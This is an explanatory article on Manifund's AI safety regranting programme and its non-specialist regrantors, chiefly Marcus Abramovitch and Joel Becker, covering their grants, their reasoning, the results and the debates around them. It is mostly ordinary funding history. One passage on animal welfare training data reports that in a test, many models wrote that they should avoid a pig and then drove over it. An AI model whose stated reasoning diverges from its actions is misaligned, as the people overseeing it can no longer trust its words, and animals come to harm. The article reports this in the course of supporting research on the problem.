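# Marcus Abramovitch and other non-specialist regrantors on Manifund

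## How Manifund gave grant budgets to people outside AI safety

Manifund is an American charity that runs a website for making grants. Its main programme gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who decide where the money goes. Most of it goes to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. When the programme began in 2023, several regrantors did not work in that field. Marcus Abramovitch was a trader who gave away much of what he earned, known as earning to give. Joel Becker had a background in economics and a very wide circle of contacts. Gavriel Kleinwaks worked on pandemic prevention. Whether people like these can choose well in a field outside their own depends partly on how much control the programme gives them and on who picked them.

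### From donor to grantee

In regranting, a donor who lacks the time or the knowledge of the field to choose grants gives money to Manifund's registered charity and divides it among regrantors. The donor can later raise the budget of any regrantor who seems to be doing well. A regrantor may approach someone who has not asked for money, and applicants can also post proposals on the site for any regrantor to fund. The regrantor decides alone and publishes a rationale for each grant. At launch, Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

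Before approving a grant, Manifund's staff check that it is legitimate, legal and in keeping with the charity's mission. This is a much lighter test than judging whether the grant is a good idea. Manifund's rules let it veto a grant "for any reason", but it promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement. Charities and individuals can receive grants, companies may be eligible after some vetting, and political campaigns are ineligible. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though staff check those more closely. Once staff approve a grant, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient can withdraw it.

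Manifund publishes who gave each grant, who got it, how much it was, and why it was made. It sends people whose projects need to stay private to other funders. In the comments on the launch post, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen put the chance that the policy would change within a year at perhaps 30 percent. Manifund kept the policy, and without it hardly anyone outside Manifund could judge how the non-specialists did.

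### The Future Fund and the committees

The model came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund gave budgets to regrantors in 2022 and concluded that the method was very promising for finding new people and projects. It ended when FTX collapsed that November. Manifund openly credits the fund's influence, and *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) traces much of the charity's present work directly to the fund's approach. ("Carol" is the name under which Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm, first worked at Manifund.) Manifold, the prediction market company that Manifund grew out of, had also received $1 million through a Future Fund regrant, structured as an investment.

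Unlike the Future Fund, whose money came from one source, Manifund opened its programme to any donor and put every grant on a public page. It had about $2 million to distribute, while the Future Fund, according to Manifund, had given out roughly $100 million over six months. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors, but Manifund did not. Chen thought it would be hard to design a payment scheme without creating bad incentives, and chose to launch first and return to the question later.

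The usual alternative to a regrantor is a committee. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-run future, uses one. A commenter on the launch post who had served on it explained that members score each proposal and the fund supports those whose average score is high enough. If one member thinks a proposal is superb and the others doubt it, it will probably be rejected, whereas on Manifund a regrantor who liked it that much could fund it alone. That regrantor could also fund a bad idea, because no colleague's low score would prevent it.

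Two other large funders appear often in the histories of Manifund's grantees. Coefficient Giving employs full-time grantmakers, and was still called Open Philanthropy when it issued its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical safety research. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose own main funder is Coefficient, describes it as the largest funder in the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs periodic rounds in which a panel recommends grants, with most of the money coming from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund says that all three funders mostly wait for applications, whereas its regrantors can initiate grants themselves. It concedes that Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though slower, have much more money, and it considers them better suited to funding an organisation's yearly budget.

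Regrants can be far smaller than grants from large funders. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI, has received about $26 million since 2022. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in its database of AI safety grants, lists $23.1 million of that from Coefficient Giving and $2.1 million from Tallinn. Three Manifund regrantors, including Abramovitch, gave a total of $27,500. A regrant adds very little to the budget of an organisation like this, but it can matter a great deal to someone with no other funder, and Manifund has increasingly steered its regrantors towards such people.

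### Who chose whom in 2023

Manifund announced the programme in the summer of 2023 with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million, and funders from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, added smaller sums. The round was to last six months or until the money ran out. Manifund invited proposals in AI safety and AI governance, as well as forecasting, biological risk and building the effective altruism movement. It thought it could best serve people who needed between $1,000 and $200,000.

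The donor who provided most of the money nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets. Manifund's own small software team picked those with $50,000 budgets, including most of the non-specialists.

Chen wrote that Manifund did not require regrantors to have grantmaking experience and might even prefer people with little of it, since senior grantmakers could usually find money for a good opportunity anyway. Abramovitch guessed that he was chosen for his forecasting on Manifold, where users bet play money on future events. That gave him a track record in predicting events in general, but not in picking research projects. In reply to a reader who wanted a more geographically varied group, he said that living in Latin America had basically no effect on what he chose to fund. Chen and his colleague Rachel Weinberg agreed with the reader's complaint and admitted that the first cohort leaned heavily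 towards the San Francisco Bay Area.

Chen and Weinberg had given themselves grant budgets of $50,000 each. They were building the site and wanted to use it as a regrantor would. Weinberg reported that doing so had led them to change the questions regrantors answered and the way the site displayed funding targets. She had initially told Chen she did not want the role, and she wrote that nobody would hire her as a grantmaker in another context. Some readers objected to the arrangement, especially because she and Chen were married.

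Becker and Renan Araujo joined a week after the launch. Fifteen people had applied for budgets by then, and Manifund had taken on these two and shortlisted four more. Araujo helped to start new projects at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and had contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America who might bring him opportunities that other grantmakers would miss. Manifund chose Becker for the projects he had already started, his many connections in effective altruism, and his record as the most profitable forecaster on Manifold. It valued both men's deal flow, the supply of funding opportunities that reach a grantmaker, at least as much as any knowledge of AI.

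Regrantors committed money slowly at first, with about $70,000 across six large grants after a week. Chen guessed this was because regrantors were busy, the public notes took time to write, and people were playing "funder chicken", each waiting for somebody else to pay. Manifund organised an evening session for writing up grants together. The pace then picked up, and in a later update Manifund reported 60 requests for funding in a month and $670,000 committed out of an initial $1.9 million.

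### What "non-specialist" means here

A non-specialist regrantor is someone who did not work in AI safety when they received their first budget. They may still be an expert in another field. Kleinwaks had professional knowledge of pandemic prevention, so she was a specialist when she judged projects in that area and a non-specialist only when she judged AI projects. A non-specialist may also have experience giving money away, since a trader who earns to give may have donated for years. AI researchers can be just as new to grantmaking as traders.

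The date of a grant matters because regrantors changed jobs. In 2025 Becker became a member of technical staff at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and he co-wrote some of its most discussed research. By 2026 he was at the AI company Anthropic, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*. His 2023 grants are therefore much better evidence of what an outsider can do than those he has made since joining METR. Abramovitch's position has changed less. He now works in the AI industry, as a statistician at Mechanize, but AI safety is not his job. By 2025, though, he had been reading safety proposals for two years and was no longer a newcomer, as he had been in the first round.

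Some others roughly fit the definition. Chen and Weinberg are software builders, and Nuño Sempere is a forecaster, although his two grants in the most recent cycle totalled $100. Araujo is a borderline case, since the projects he incubated dealt with long-term risks generally and he has since become director of programmes at an AI policy institute. There was also the pseudonymous Qualy the Lightbulb, the only past regrantor Manifund has hinted at regretting.

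### The size of the programme and the 2026 round

*Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public dashboard, lists 22 regrantors and a total of $5.1 million given in 331 grants to 201 projects by July 2026. The average grant is a little over $15,000, but a few large grants raise that figure. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, about three-quarters of the 146 grants were for roughly $10,000 or less. Regrantors also fund the same projects as one another. Five of them gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI, and $200,000 of that came from one person. Each regrantor decides alone, but the decisions are public, so the others can see which projects have already received money.

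The mix of people changed after the first round. When Manifund announced its 2025 programme, with $2.25 million raised, it described its regrantors as experts in AI safety and gave each of them at least $100,000. The first ten included researchers from Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, as well as Becker, who was listed as a METR employee. Abramovitch was not on that list, but he made about $95,000 in grants during the cycle. Chen made slightly less, and together they accounted for under a tenth of the $2.0 million that regrantors spent. The experiment with outsiders therefore took place mainly in 2023 and has since been a small part of the programme. The programme is itself small compared with AI safety grantmaking as a whole. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide direct hundreds of millions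 of dollars a year.

For 2026, Manifund set a minimum fundraising goal of $2 million and an ambitious goal of $5 million. The minimum would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start, plus top-ups for those whose grants looked exciting. With $5 million, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and another 20 with $50,000 each. Manifund asks donors to add 5 percent for its running costs. A later post gave a different plan for the $2 million, naming more than thirty people to whom Manifund would like to give $50,000 each. The list includes Abramovitch, Becker and Weinberg, but also many employees of AI companies and heads of safety organisations. The category closest to the thinking behind the 2023 intake, people with interesting networks, has one name, a college student on leave. Manifund remarks there that the list could use more people of this kind.

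Many of the people on that list had agreed to serve, but others had not yet answered. As of early December 2026, Manifund does not appear to have announced how much it has raised towards either target or who has received a budget for the year.

*Why self-fund your regranting* describes another way that people can now become Manifund regrantors. Anyone with at least $50,000 of their own to donate in 2026 can join, and Manifund will handle the grant agreements and payments. Strictly speaking, this is no longer regranting, because the donor and the regrantor are the same person. The scheme suits employees of AI companies whose shares have become easier to sell, and Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has now gone public. It would equally suit a trader with no background in AI safety, who could join without anyone at Manifund noticing his forecasts first.

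## Marcus Abramovitch's grants and the reasons he gave

Abramovitch was a chemistry PhD student and a professional poker player before he became managing partner of AltX, a cryptocurrency hedge fund. He was also the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year. *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2026) puts his lifetime donations at about $1.5 million, over 60 percent of his earnings, with most of it going to animal welfare. By 2026 he was working at Mechanize, a company that sells AI developers simulated tasks for training their models. When he started regranting, he had a lot of practice at betting on incomplete information, but by his own account he knew too little about AI safety to judge much of the research.

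On his Manifund profile, Abramovitch explained how he planned to choose grants. He thought that people in effective altruism exaggerated the ways a grant could backfire and so took too little risk. He believed that people learn more by working on a problem than theorising about it, and he would rather fund someone building a way to detect deception in AI systems than someone who wanted time to retrain. He was wary of projects with bad incentives. Above all, he cared more about funding able people who shared his values than about funding good ideas. He called himself "a very good judge of people" and said he would fund a capable person he knew even if he could not properly assess the research.

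### The 2023 budget

Manifund gave him $50,000 to start and another $50,000 after he had committed $40,000. He divided $98,949 among eight projects and returned the remaining $1,051. About three-quarters of the money went to technical AI safety, much of it to interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model.

| Project | Amount | What he mainly relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom's independent interpretability research | $25,000 | An expert's endorsement and Bloom's published work |
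| Experiments on how to present effective altruism to the public | $16,650 | A recommendation from someone he trusted |
| Steering AI models with data from brain-computer interfaces | $15,000 | An interview with the project's leader, and outside reviews |
| Developmental interpretability (later Timaeus) | $10,000 | His impression of the researchers, and their low cost |
| Apollo Research | $9,999 | The talent of the team and its focus on deception |
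| Forecasts of the effects of AI policies | $9,000 | The lead forecaster's record, and the low cost |
| Kunvar's study of features inside language models | $8,500 | Knowing the researcher personally |
| New directions in alignment research | $4,800 | Endorsements from two researchers |

Abramovitch also wanted to support animals. He admired the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gets farmed shrimp stunned before slaughter, but his budget was meant for improving humanity's long-run future. He offered the project a token $1 and said he would donate to it himself later.

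### What became of four of the grants

Bloom's grant was the largest and probably the easiest to defend. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, had made Bloom his top choice among the applicants in the Nonlinear Network, which circulates proposals to funders. Bloom also helped maintain TransformerLens, the main software package for interpretability research, and had written two posts that Abramovitch thought were very good. Abramovitch worried only that Bloom might do better in a team with experienced colleagues. Some months later, Abramovitch rated the grant 10 out of 10. Bloom has since led an interpretability team at the UK's AI Security Institute. It is hard to tell how much the grant contributed to this, because Nanda had also said that many people wanted to hire Bloom.

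Abramovitch gave $10,000 to Timaeus, where Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to study how structure forms inside a model during training. They were drawing on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such systems learn, but Abramovitch wrote that he was "not equipped to judge" its merits. He reasoned that the field needed a variety of approaches, that these researchers were cheap, and that the project would bring a talented one, Daniel Murfet, into AI safety. His grant carried the project past a $125,000 funding threshold. He also disclosed that he might hire one of the team as a consultant for his business. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave the group about $500,000, he put further grants on hold. Manifund has since tried to calculate the return on his $10,000.

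Abramovitch gave Apollo Research $9,999 when Marius Hobbhahn was just starting it. He thought several of its staff could have worked at top AI companies, and that within four years it might be able to spend more than $20 million a year productively. He found it expensive per person and could not understand why the big funders did not cover all its costs. He said he would bet that, after a year and a half to two years, Apollo would have outperformed most grants per dollar, though he admitted it would be very hard to define the bet clearly enough to settle it. Apollo became an established organisation, and Manifund recruited one of its researchers as a regrantor in 2025. Abramovitch does not appear to have made the per-dollar comparison since.

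Abramovitch's $15,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart is the clearest example of his belief in backing people. Thiergart wanted to use data from brain-computer interfaces to help develop activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally. Abramovitch wrote that he knew far too little about either alignment or neurotechnology to judge the idea, and called the grant "far more of a bet on the people than on the project." He was impressed by how clearly Thiergart explained it. The money was supposed to get the project started until others contributed. Months later, the project had still not reached the minimum funding it needed to begin, and the money was still in Thiergart's account. She expected to decide by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return it. Abramovitch praised her honesty and remained "bullish" on her,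 but he does not seem to have posted what happened to the $15,000.

Thiergart went on to lead the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. Abramovitch and Chen cite her, along with Bloom, Hoogland and Hobbhahn, as evidence of his eye for talent. Her later career suggests that he judged her well, but the grant can't have contributed much to it, because the project it funded had not begun. The list also leaves out the other four grants, which made up 39 percent of the money. One of these, to Kunvar, fits the case for regranting especially well. Abramovitch knew from many conversations that Kunvar was very smart, doubted that other funders would see it, and so thought himself "pretty uniquely able to make this grant." He has apparently not reported how it turned out.

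### From interpretability to media, animals and scams

Manifund gave Abramovitch another $100,000 in 2025, and by mid-2026 he had spent about $99,000 on eight more projects. Only one, Krishna Patel's, was conventional technical safety research. Patel received $24,110 to work on confining a language model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to one part of the model while keeping its other abilities intact. After a 45-minute call, Abramovitch had no major reservations and expected the grant to turn out much like Bloom's.

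Abramovitch gave another $20,000 to CaML, which works to make AI systems consider animals' interests. He found it hard to imagine a good future in which AI did not value all sentient life. He disclosed that he sat on CaML's board and had helped write its application. The conflict of interest is therefore public, but it is a large one for a grant that one person decides. A funder with a committee could have asked him to recuse himself.

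He spent $40,000, the largest share, on media. He gave $20,000 to a YouTube channel about progress studies, the study of how societies become richer and more capable. Its creator had been writing scripts for a fast-growing AI safety channel, and Abramovitch recognised that the grant would draw him away. He made it anyway because he thought people should generally work on what they want to. He gave $7,500 to the Tarbell Center and $5,000 to *Making God*, a documentary about AI risk. He gave another $7,500 to a group making videos about free speech in Britain, on the argument that humanity needs open debate to arrive at good values. The free speech grant has very little to do with AI, and the progress studies grant is only loosely connected to it.

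The remaining grants were $10,000 for research on AI-generated scams aimed at older people and $5,000 for a study of how cost-effective AI safety media is. Abramovitch hoped the scam researcher would build a filter that email providers could use. He had come to think that much of the work of making AI go well would be finding and reducing harms it was already causing, and that explaining AI to the general public was among the most neglected tasks. His lack of research training also mattered less in these subjects. Technical safety's share of his spending fell from about three-quarters in 2023 to about a quarter. The grants are recent, and he does not seem to have published results for them yet.

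### The price of a TikTok clip

Abramovitch was interested in media but was not easily persuaded to fund it. In August 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who had directed a documentary about the Californian AI bill SB 1047, asked for $40,000 to post AI safety clips on TikTok and YouTube for 20 weeks. He planned to cut one to three clips a day from existing interviews. His Manifund proposal, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions of people*, requested the equivalent of about $100,000 a year, which he said he could earn as a machine learning engineer in France.

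Abramovitch asked whether Trazzi's work was really full-time. He thought the salary showed that spending in effective altruism had become excessive, and he did not believe non-profits should match the most people could earn elsewhere. He thought funders should consider both what a dollar achieves and what the same result would cost from someone else. He was confident that students, or people in poorer countries, could deliver four or five times as much for the same money. He also apologised for singling Trazzi out, since he had the same complaint about many AI safety projects.

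Trazzi replied that he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for clips and another two or three editing and uploading them. He had paid himself for only two of the eight or nine months he worked on the documentary, and had concluded that this was a mistake. He argued that a cheaper replacement would have to build an audience from nothing and might fail, and that few people understood both AI safety and short video. He conceded that an engineer's salary was a poor comparison, and pointed instead to what safety organisations already paid him for video work. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel AI Species, supported him, saying that a video 10 percent better than its rivals may get ten times as many views.

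Chen had given a small amount himself. He suspected effective altruism should pay people much more, and he was happy to think of the grant partly as a belated reward for the documentary. He was less sure that clips of other people's interviews did much good. But he thought informed people could reasonably disagree about a project, and said Manifund existed to let many experiments go ahead without first deciding which was best. Abramovitch accepted that any replacement would need time to build an audience, but still thought an average effective altruist interested in the subject could do the job.

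Trazzi's best-case forecast was 500,000 views a week. He reported more than double that rate, with 2.6 million views in the first two weeks and 2.4 million in the next two. Almost half of the first total came from one clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. These figures are evidence against doubts about Trazzi's reach, but they don't resolve Abramovitch's main objection, because nobody tried to get the same result for less money.

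### Measuring AI safety videos

A month later Abramovitch published an attempt to put numbers on the question. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, and began with videos because they were the easiest thing to measure. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

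Audience quality is 1 for a random person from the world's population and higher for more influential viewers. Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, relative to an average minute from Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. Abramovitch used viewing figures from creators who supplied them and otherwise assumed that people watched a third of each video. He then subtracted advertising and sponsorship revenue from the cost, which included the value of unpaid time, and divided the total by the result.

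Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that, before any adjustment for quality, a dollar would buy 10 minutes if spent paying people the average global wage to watch, and about 8 if spent on YouTube promotion. Videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or short clips.

The data had serious problems. Trazzi commented on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, that the study had understated his TikTok viewing time by a factor of about ten. He and Abramovitch also disagreed about his costs. Even using Abramovitch's higher figure of $26,000, Trazzi calculated 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the study. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for viewing time and received only view counts. Miles, whose videos were the standard against which the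 others were measured, thought the study had overstated his funding and left out his popular appearances on another channel. He estimated that it had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12.

The ranking also depended heavily on the choice of unit. One commenter suspected that the first minute somebody watches matters far more than the hundredth, and recalculated the table by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's TikTok channel first by a wide margin. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. Another reader compared measuring viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases they prevent. The audience scores were shaky too, because they drew on an informal survey of about 50 people, nearly all of whom Abramovitch had met at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local social evening.

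Abramovitch had warned that the study should not cause large shifts in funding, and he published his spreadsheet so readers could use their own weights. Mox still used a similar estimate, about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, to argue for a paid three-month fellowship for 20 video creators. The study is a reasonable first attempt at comparing channels, but its errors are too large for it to show whether Trazzi's salary was too high.

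### Doubts about forecasting

Abramovitch was just as demanding about forecasting, which had probably won him his budget. In 2023 he gave $9,000 for forecasts of AI policies, but wrote that the field already received about ten times too much money. He made an exception because this work might inform decisions, while most of the funding went to platforms. He also called the Long-Term Future Fund's support for Manifold one of its worst grants, since the company already had private investors.

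Abramovitch later made his full case in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimated that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without showing that it had led to better decisions. He contrasted this with animal charities, which could point to hens out of cages, and malaria charities, which could point to lives saved. He expected some readers to defend the grants as hits-based giving, where a few large successes may make up for many failures, but argued that this approach also requires funders to stop when the successes do not come. He thought forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the community's culture.

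The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute answered that much of its influence on AI companies and governments was confidential. As a public example, he said that one of the institute's forecasting tournaments had helped to inspire a Coefficient Giving call for better AI benchmarks. Abramovitch responded that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. Another reply defended forecasting as a way to find talented people, and mentioned Abramovitch's own early grants and Becker. That argument is close to Manifund's reason for choosing Abramovitch, and it is compatible with his view that the forecasts themselves have been of little use.

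### The Falcon Fund and Mechanize

In April 2026 Manifund launched the Falcon Fund, which Abramovitch runs alone and without a salary. It gives animal welfare projects $25,000 to $150,000, usually within a week, and is particularly interested in how advanced AI will affect animals. Abramovitch and Chen argued that AI safety funders mostly ignore animals, while animal welfare funders plan as if the world will look much the same in ten years. They wanted to fund tests of how AI models treat animals and an organisation to watch how factory farms use AI. They hoped to raise $2 million by May 15.

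*Manifund's Falcon Fund* presented Abramovitch's 2023 grants as a reason to trust him with the money. Alongside them, it mentioned that he had "nudged" his friend Ege Erdil to start Mechanize and offered the company its first investment. Michael Dickens objected in a comment that Mechanize did not belong in a safety record because it aims to build AI that replaces human labour and denies that misaligned AI is a serious risk. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the announcement, a critic quoted Mechanize's argument that automating every job would be desirable and that society should speed it up.

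Abramovitch said that he had not nudged Erdil, who was starting the company anyway. He said he had invested because he expected a good return, and that his money replaced part of what another investor would have put in. The investment had done well, he said, and without it he would have donated less to animal welfare than the roughly $450,000 he had given in the previous five months. He added that anyone comfortable investing in AI companies should be comfortable with Mechanize, which sells to them, though the LessWrong critic was comfortable with neither. Abramovitch has also written that his work at Mechanize is very important for AI safety, but that he can't say much about it.

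Chen took responsibility for the anecdote and said he now understood that Abramovitch's main contribution had been to persuade the founders that a non-profit was the wrong structure for their plans. Chen considered Mechanize good or at least neutral, partly because he thinks most businesses benefit the world and partly because he values the coding tools that its products help to improve. If Abramovitch's account is right, his investment made little difference to whether Mechanize existed. That weakens the criticism of him, but it also means Manifund had little reason to include the story as proof of his skill at starting organisations.

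The fund's first grant was $20,000 to a team led by Constance Li of Sentient Futures. The team is writing examples in which AI systems treat animals well and explain why. AI companies could use these in mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. In his rationale on Manifund, *Animal Welfare Midtraining Data Creation*, Abramovitch conceded that a project of this size was unlikely to affect models much, but he funded it because he knew of no other grantmaker who would. A reader asked whether such training would change a model's decisions or only its vocabulary. Jasmine Brazilek, who works on animal welfare benchmarks, replied that in one test many models wrote that they should avoid a pig and then drove over it.

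Abramovitch declared no conflict of interest for this grant. Brazilek then commented that CaML was also part of the effort. Abramovitch had been on CaML's board when he funded it through his regranting budget, and it is unclear whether he was still on the board at the time of this grant.

Manifund does not appear to have published a total for the fund. On the fund's Manifund page, one supporter reported giving $15,000, another offered about $10,000, and several made small or symbolic donations. After the launch, Chen reopened the page with a lower minimum so that Abramovitch could make a first grant. When he made the grant, Abramovitch wrote that the project could use more than $20,000 and that he did not know how much money the fund would get.

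## How Joel Becker and Gavriel Kleinwaks dealt with the limits of their expertise

When Abramovitch could not judge a piece of research, he often funded it anyway if he trusted the researcher. Becker and Kleinwaks, who each started with $50,000 in 2023, tried harder to avoid research they could not judge. Becker looked for grants whose merits did not depend on technical questions, and Kleinwaks looked for projects in her own field.

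### Becker's plan

Becker had more research training than most of the outsiders. According to AI Engineer's *Joel Becker*, a conference profile, he had studied economics and econometrics, held a research fellowship at Harvard and led a 2021 study on genetic prediction. None of this was in AI safety, and when he became a regrantor he wrote that he had no serious expertise in any area. He thought his advantage was an unusually large professional network. He had once run a selective fellowship and come to think he was good at choosing people for it, and he expected to be equally good at choosing among people his contacts recommended.

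He wanted to improve how AI safety and biosecurity projects got funded, even if that made his own grants look less impressive. He planned to work quickly, question proposals in public and share what he learned with other regrantors. He would look for projects that other funders might miss because they were too small or too political, or because the people behind them were little known or hadn't thought of asking for money. He would be wary of any grant that required him to decide whether one AI safety research agenda was better than another, and of ideas so obviously good that somebody else would fund them.

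Becker's Manifund profile lists eight projects from that year, totaling $51,000. He could go slightly over his budget because other people had added to it.

| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's coverage of China and AI | $17,550 |
| Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group | $10,000 |
| ALERT, a planned emergency team for global catastrophes | $8,000 |
| Robert Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200 |
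| Holly Elmore's campaign for a pause in developing the most advanced AI | $2,500 |
| The Base Rate Times, a news site built on forecasts | $2,500 |
| Zhonghao He's comparison of neuroscience and interpretability | $1,750 |
| Alexa Pan's explainer on China's cybersecurity emergency centre | $1,500 |

The list follows his plan closely. Elmore and ChinaTalk were hard for charitable funders to support. Long, He and Pan asked for money only because Becker encouraged them to. Open Philanthropy had more or less decided against funding ALERT and Good Ancestors. Becker also chose not to fund several projects that excited him, because he thought others could assess them more easily, and grantmakers with more expertise did fund them.

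### Five weeks of Robert Long's time

Long was a philosopher who studied whether AI systems could be conscious and whether they might matter morally. He and Becker had been housemates for a couple of months in early 2023. Long told Becker that conscious AI might arrive fairly soon, and that he wanted to run experiments that required access to the leading models. He had good contacts at the AI companies but wasn't sure whether to ask them for a desk and access. Becker found this hesitation "preposterous" and began pushing him to be more ambitious.

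In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long asked for five weeks' salary. Becker worked out that Long was spending about 20 hours a week on media requests, job applications and fundraising. He rounded the five-week total of 100 hours up to 120 and priced it at $60 an hour, giving $7,200. He doubted that Long needed the money, and he knew he could change only part of how Long spent his time. He admitted he was "extremely out-of-my-depth" on the experiments and said he was relying on Long not to make foolish decisions. This is close to how Abramovitch chose, but Becker was paying an established expert to do more of the work he already thought most important.

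Other donors supplied the rest of the $12,000 Long had asked for. Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" on his Manifund profile, *Robert Long*. He had used the time it gave him to finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether an AI system's statements about itself could be evidence of its moral status, and the paper grew into a small research programme. About a year after the grant, he founded Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* counts the grant among the programme's greatest successes, noting that Eleos has raised over $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluations officially commissioned by an AI developer, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Eleos had a staff of three when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Long in November 2025.

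It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Becker's $7,200 grant. Long was already working with Perez when Becker made it, so the money probably sped up the paper rather than causing it. Becker was right about Long, but perhaps underestimated his second collaboration, with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, which excited Becker less because it involved no experiments. Long and Sebo went on to lead one of the field's main reports. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that AI companies already had responsibilities as a result.

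### ChinaTalk

Becker's largest grant went to a newsletter and podcast about China and technology that Jordan Schneider ran part-time on about $35,000 a year. In his proposal, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, Schneider asked for $150,000 so he could give up consulting and hire someone to cover China and AI safety. Becker had listened to the podcast for years and thought it was fantastic. But he called himself a novice on China and worried that better-informed people might not consider Schneider an expert. He also found the proposal unfocused and could not understand why nobody else was paying for something so good and cheap.

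Becker wrote that other funders might have reasons for not funding Schneider that did not apply to Becker himself, such as a fear of controversy or a reluctance to make small grants. They might also know something about Schneider that Becker did not. He posted a list of questions, but Schneider preferred to answer many of them in private, and the two had a call. Becker learned that funders and advertisers were nervous about China, partly for political reasons, and that effective altruists in particular avoided anything that resembled an AI race. Schneider had also only recently started looking for donations.

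Becker also learned that Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider a grant of this size. Schneider had left this out of his proposal. Becker took the omission as a sign that Schneider was bad at writing for Manifund's regrantors, and as evidence against his suspicion that Schneider, a persuasive host, was mildly manipulating him.

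By then the grant seemed too good to be true, so Becker consulted two people he trusted: a China expert who had once doubted Schneider's technical knowledge, and a senior researcher who had advised Becker on an earlier selection process. Both were excited about the grant. Becker offered $10,000 and said he would urge other regrantors to bring the total to at least $50,000. He later added $5,000 and some smaller sums, although he said he had become "more bearish" and did not explain why.

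Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and regrantor, also contributed. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), by Manifund's Jesse Richardson, put the total from the two men at $37,000 and listed the grant as one of the programme's three best in AI safety. ChinaTalk had grown from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 and had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed it. It now has five full-time staff and lists Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures and Anthropic among its past funders.

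However, the newsletter was already growing quickly. Schneider reported in his proposal that its audience had grown by 140 percent in the previous year, which was faster than it grew afterwards. The grant's clearest effect was to let him do less consulting at a time when no other charitable funder was supporting him. Becker had found that opportunity by investigating why it was still available, which he could do without knowing much about China.

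### What Becker thought of his own record

Becker later published a review of his grants. He dated them to the second half of 2022, but this must be a slip, because he joined Manifund in 2023. He concluded that he had been "pretty wrong" about his advantage. Only the Good Ancestors grant came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and the recommender had already given its founder, Greg Sadler, a regrant elsewhere. The grant to Long was the only one that came from private knowledge he would have had anyway.

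He suggested three reasons. Good ideas for grants tend to come up in conversation, and 2023 had been an unusually isolated year for him. People do not naturally look out for opportunities on someone else's behalf. And a fraction of $50,000 was too little to start an organisation, so nobody brought him proposals of that size. Manifund had picked him partly for his connections, but his experience suggests that a large network does not automatically bring in grant opportunities.

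Becker doubted his judgement at first but later became happier with it. He had been the first donor to nearly all of the projects he funded, and most later received significant money from others, with ChinaTalk the main exception at the time. Other regrantors had endorsed or deferred to his reasoning on four of them, and a donor who topped up regrantors' budgets had given most of the money to him. This shows that his peers respected him, but it is weak evidence of whether the projects did any good. When other regrantors deferred to him, they were not assessing the projects independently.

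Regranting also changed how he thought about his own donations. Before, he had enjoyed discussing which charities were best without feeling very responsible for the answer. Now a project might not happen if he turned it down, he might look foolish in front of his professional peers, and he was choosing among projects that nobody had yet approved. He thought these social pressures mattered much more than the larger sums. He planned to stop his recurring donations and give larger amounts less often, after more thought. He was prepared to leave the Giving What We Can Pledge, a promise to donate a share of one's income, if the new approach went against its spirit.

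He expected returns to diminish quickly, so he doubted that an individual regrantor could give away much more money equally well. He gave away about seven times as much in his next round.

### Becker as a specialist

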